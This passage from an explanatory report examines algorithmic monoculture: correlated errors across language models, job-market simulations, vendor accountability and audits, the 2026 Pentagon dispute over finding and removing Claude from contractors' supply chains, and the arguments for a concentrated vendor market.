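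total with the algorithm = U(H) + U(AH) < U(H) + U(HH) = total with recruiters

U(H) is the average value of the person hired by a firm that goes first and uses its own recruiters. U(AH) and U(HH) are the same average for a firm that goes second and uses its own recruiters, after its rival has used the algorithm (AH) or recruiters (HH). The inequality follows from the second condition. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both firms a definite reason to buy it, but the total value of their hires stays lower than if both had used recruiters.

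The theorem shows that the trap exists, but it doesn't show that the trap is common or does much harm. In the example, the loss is less than 0.5%. If the algorithm's figure were 0.44 instead of 0.46, the total would rise to 12.47 and the firms would be better off using the algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the possible losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Employers therefore have little to fear from this effect, but they can't assume that a tool that outperforms their recruiters in a trial will still be an improvement once competitors buy it too.

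### Do different models make different mistakes?

Vendors could reduce shared failures by using different companies' models, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

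One pair of models, from Google and the business software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. There may be an innocent explanation, but outsiders might use this kind of comparison to spot a shared origin that neither company has disclosed.

Other tests have also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%,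 worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These results weaken the case for a common safeguard, in which a vendor has one model write a report and another check it. The second model may miss an error because it would have made the same one, though it can still catch errors that only the first model makes. The tests mostly used questions with a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how often two meeting summarisers would invent the same deadline. Poor audio would affect both summarisers, but each vendor's instructions and search methods might lead to different errors.

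Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs and 20 language models. Every firm advertised the same job and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 75% if all the firms had used the same model and 0.3% if they had chosen applicants independently (0.75^20). Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably unsuited to the job.

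A second version of the simulation, in which each firm could fill only one job, gave a more favourable picture of a shared model. Applicants who were hired were more likely to get a job they wanted, because firms competed for the same people, who could then choose between them. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely under random hiring. This is fairer to people with little time to apply, but worse for people the model consistently underrates, because sending more applications helps them less.

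### Who can make a vendor answer?

Customers can discipline a vendor by leaving, if they can see that something is wrong and have an alternative. A housing association that pays monthly for a meeting tool can try another one next month, but it can't easily tell whether the new tool is better, because few vendors publish error rates. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models an AI model provider that serves two competing vendors. In this scenario, policies that make vendors compete harder on quality always benefit consumers, while reducing the vendors' profits and raising the provider's. If the result holds in practice, vendors have a financial reason to resist publishing comparable error rates, and model providers have one to support publication.

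Regulators can act for customers that can't leave, but the offices responsible are often tiny. Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one full-time position to enforce its new AI law. Courts are slow, and the case against Workday has run since 2023 without a finding on whether its software discriminates. Publicity has worked faster in some cases. LexisNexis narrowed its accuracy claim after researchers tested its legal assistant, and Microsoft negotiated over Copilot after Dutch universities advised against using it. Publicity helps a small customer only if the product it uses is prominent enough for someone else to investigate.

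Outside checks are weakest in poorer countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The paper found no fully published independent audit of a system in use in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

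Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, audited a government model in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for risk, and concluded that in practice the model detected poverty. It delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody released it. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases. It couldn't get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead. A local charity, with far fewer resources than Amnesty, would have little chance of getting access.

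Many of these are government systems rather than models embedded in business software, so the count is weak evidence about products like Copilot in Nairobi or Lima. Eticas carries out audits and stands to benefit from more of them, but its explanation is still persuasive. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is money, because nobody with power over these systems has to pay for an audit, and that development banks and charities could make audits a condition of their funding. The Inter-American Development Bank has shown that this is possible by commissioning and publishing an audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate.

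Courts can also provide oversight where audits are scarce. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system, which the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional.

### Finding Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain

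In 2026, the US government tried to remove one provider's model from a very large supply chain, which tested whether organisations could find that model in the products they buy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Pentagon), demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

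The Pentagon had no ready list of where Claude was in use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 25 February the Pentagon asked two major defence contractors to assess how much they relied on the model. The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, told contractors to make their own inventory and check whether Claude was embedded in other companies' products.

In July, contractors were still sending suppliers questionnaires that asked whether anything they delivered ran on Anthropic's technology, and whether any company further down the supply chain used it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Some forms were so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either box. The answers are also limited to what the respondent knows, and suppliers often can't tell what technology is used by companies beyond their direct partners.

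Contractors could have used public documents to find Claude in some products. Microsoft lists Anthropic as a subprocessor, so a contractor could find Claude in Copilot. But Salesforce runs Claude on Amazon's cloud, so a contractor that searched only subprocessor lists for Anthropic's name might have missed it. The contractor would have needed to know to check Salesforce's page of supported models.

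In this episode, finding an embedded model was slow and relied heavily on suppliers' answers, even for customers with the Pentagon behind them. Nobody has published a count of the uses they missed. A housing association that wanted to avoid a particular provider would have to ask its suppliers the same questions, with far less power to insist on an answer.

Removing the model was also difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Quartz quotes Pentagon official Emil Michael as saying the department couldn't "just rip out" the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single provider of language models. Of the two, Claude was a chokepoint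 only for the customer that had approved just one model for a critical setting.

The courts have split, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, set one aside on 27 August. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that she found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, holding that the department had good grounds to see Claude in its systems as a security risk.

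Supporters of the government argue that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, but agrees with Lin that courts may review national security decisions. Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for its views. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes other US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

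Both sides have a point about dependence, since a provider's terms can limit what a customer does with software bought from another company, and a customer as large as the Pentagon can seriously harm a provider. But because the dispute was about permitted uses rather than faulty output, it shows that a government can exclude a provider, but not that it can make one correct its mistakes. Smaller customers can't do either.

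### The case for a single control point

A vendor that serves thousands of organisations can also protect them in ways they could not manage alone. If its meeting tool starts dropping the word "not" from summaries, its engineers can correct the fault for every customer in an afternoon. A fix can take longer when it depends on each customer. Many hospitals, for example, were slow to do the local work needed to replace Epic's first sepsis model.

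A vendor can also run much larger tests. Ruling out a fault that affects one summary in 10,000 means grading about 30,000 summaries, which takes about 5,000 hours. No housing association could spare that much time, but spread over a vendor's 10,000 customers, it comes to half an hour each. The vendor also receives complaints from all of them, so it can recognise a pattern in what looks to each customer like a single odd summary.

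Vendors can also switch model providers faster than a customer with its own contract, who would have to find and test a replacement alone. Switching protects customers from outages and price rises more than from wrong answers, because the replacement may share many of the old model's errors.

The strongest argument for a concentrated market is that it is easier to regulate. An office with less than one full-time employee can't inspect 156 employers, but it might be able to inspect the one vendor that scores applicants for all of them. A single order to that vendor could fix a problem at every employer. Splitting the market among hundreds of small vendors would make failures less likely to coincide, but it would leave most of those vendors with no outside scrutiny.

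All of this depends on the vendor looking for the right faults and having a reason to fix them. A vendor loses little when its tool wrongly rejects an applicant, unless a court or regulator makes it pay. It may also overlook a problem that appears only when each customer's results are examined separately, as in the pymetrics data. US regulators usually look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and that those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

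An inspector who saw only pymetrics' overall figures would have found nothing wrong. Each employer could have checked its own positions but couldn't have seen that the same people were failing elsewhere. Only pymetrics held the records that could show both problems. Outsiders found these problems because pymetrics shared its data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or block the research.
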